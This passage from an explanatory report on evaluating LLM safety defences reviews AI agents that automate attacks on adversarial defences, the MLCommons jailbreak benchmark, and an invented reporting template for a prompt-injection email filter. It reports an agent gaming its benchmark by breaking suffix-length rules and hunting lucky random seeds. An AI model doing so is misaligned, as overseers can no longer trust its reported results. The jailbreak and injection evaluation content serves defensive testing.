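| Attack with one step | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Attack with many steps | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, breaking 21% of the real defences. Its main difficulty was getting the defences' software into a usable form, which it failed to do for 20 of the 51. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. Fixing misleading gradients is the part of the work that needs an expert, and no agent managed it.

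Results on simplified code were misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the real ones (a figure caption in the paper says 17%), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% and 21%. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. Breaking an implementation doesn't prove that the original defence is broken, because some implementations were simplified or used poor settings.

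In the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published in July 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and several agents together broke 37%. Those models are now well over a year old, so the scores probably understate what current agents could do.

Claudini's 2026 results support the same conclusion. Its agents began with 33 published attack methods and repeatedly proposed, ran and revised new ones. Against an open safety filter from OpenAI, the best older method succeeded on 48% of 40 held-out requests, while the agents' best methods from two separate runs succeeded on 75% and 80%. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known ideas. Without the earlier methods to start from, the agents did much worse.

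The paper argues that every new defence should withstand this kind of automated research. That is a reasonable minimum for open models, where the attacker can compute gradients. But the agents were mostly improving general attack algorithms and didn't have to work out why an unfamiliar defence was failing. If such an agent breaks a defence, nobody needs to pay an expert to show that the defence is weak, but an expert should still examine any defence that the agent fails to break and that users depend on.

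The agents also need supervision. When one ran out of genuine improvements, it began using suffixes longer than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. Its score on the development case improved greatly, but the tricks didn't work on the held-out targets. A benchmark that uses agents should therefore enforce its limits in code that the agents can't change, and score the final attack on cases the agents haven't seen.

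### MLCommons and NIST

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, puts comparability first. Its first jailbreak benchmark, which Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) describe in *AILuminate Security*, sends each model 1,200 risky requests in their plain form. It then applies a fixed set of known jailbreak tactics to the same requests and scores all the replies with the same judge. The main result is

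$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe rate without attack} - \text{safe rate under attack}$$

Across 39 open-weight models, the safe rate fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack, a gap of about 20 points, and 35 of the models received a lower grade. The gap alone can mislead. Among the twelve kinds of request, sexual content had the smallest gap, at 6 points, but also the lowest safe rate both before and after the attacks. MLCommons is therefore sensible to report both safe rates along with the gap.

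Using the same judge doesn't guarantee a fair comparison here either. In a test on attacked prompts, the judge wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable replies and missed 17.1% of harmful ones. At that rate, it would flag 29.7% of replies even from a perfectly safe model. Yet it flagged only 20.1% of replies to the plain requests, so its false-alarm rate must be lower there. Some of the 20-point gap may therefore come from the judge. Applying the correction formula given earlier to the attacked replies would lower their harmful share from 39.9% to about 19%. Correcting the gap itself would also require the judge's error rates on the plain requests. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge isn't accurate enough for a full release.

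The test is also fairly mild, because it uses only templates and encodings in a single message and no optimised attacks. Every tactic counts equally, so adding a useless one makes every model look safer. Maple and colleagues address the choice of tactics in their February 2026 proposal for later versions. The proposal assigns each prompt to exactly one category, based on how the prompt manipulates the model. Only Tier 1 attacks count towards the reported results, while Tiers 2 and 3 are for research. This keeps the official score stable, but a dangerous new attack in a research tier would presumably not affect it until MLCommons moved the attack to Tier 1.

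Goel and colleagues also explain how their results fit the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. They place the hazard categories under its "Map" heading, the scores and judge checks under "Measure", the choice of safeguards under "Manage" and the versioned records under "Govern". This helps an organisation use the results, but not decide how strong the attacker should be. CAISI, the NIST centre whose agent tests appear above, kept AgentDojo as a shared base and added new attacks and repeated attempts. This approach is close to a fixed core with a stricter track.

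### A reporting template

The template below describes an invented defence, Filter F, which screens the emails an AI agent reads. The template draws partly on the records that Goel and colleagues recommend keeping for auditors.

| What to state | Entry for Filter F |
|---|---|
| Claim | Stops injected instructions from outsiders who can send the user email |
| System | Exact versions of the model and filter, filter threshold, system prompt, tools, test dates |
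| Test cases | 200 pairs of user task and attacker's goal from a named public set, with none removed |
| Attacker's access | Knows how F works and sees whether each attack succeeded, but not F's scores |
| Attacker's limits | One email of up to 500 words per attempt, with up to 200 queries per case to develop it |
| Attacker's tools | Named attack software and attacker model, with the total cost |
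| Test of success | Code checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal; people check a sample of successes and failures |
| Records | Prompts, replies, random seeds and code; for withheld attacks, who holds them and how to request a test |

The first row of results uses the published setting. Each later row changes one condition from the row above, and the undefended agent faces the same kind of attack.

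| Attack success (invented) | No defence | Filter F |
|---|---|---|
| Published test, re-run (original paper: 1% with F) | 40% | 2% |
| Newer model | 20% | 1% |
| Attack optimised against the system under test | 60% | 42% |
| Attack optimised on the undefended agent only | 60% | 15% |

The last two rows show that F helps a good deal against an attacker who can't practise on it, and much less against one who can. With 200 cases, the difference between 60% and 42% is more than three standard errors, so F probably offers some protection even in the third row.

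The report also needs to show how much F disrupts normal use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most published evaluations omit false alarms, although a defence that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour. The protocol in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* also measures how often the defence asks the user for approval and how much it slows the agent down. For F, the report might list 1.5% of harmless emails blocked, a fall in completed tasks from 80% to 74%, no approval requests and a delay of 0.2 seconds per email.

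Finally, the report should give the attack's success rate after several numbers of queries, say 12% after 10 queries, 28% after 50 and 42% after 200 for Filter F. Suppose a later paper tests Filter G on the same cases and model with the same attack software, but is limited to 50 queries per case, and reports a success rate of 30%. G would look better than F if readers had only F's 42% for comparison, but F's 28% after 50 queries shows that the two filters perform about the same.
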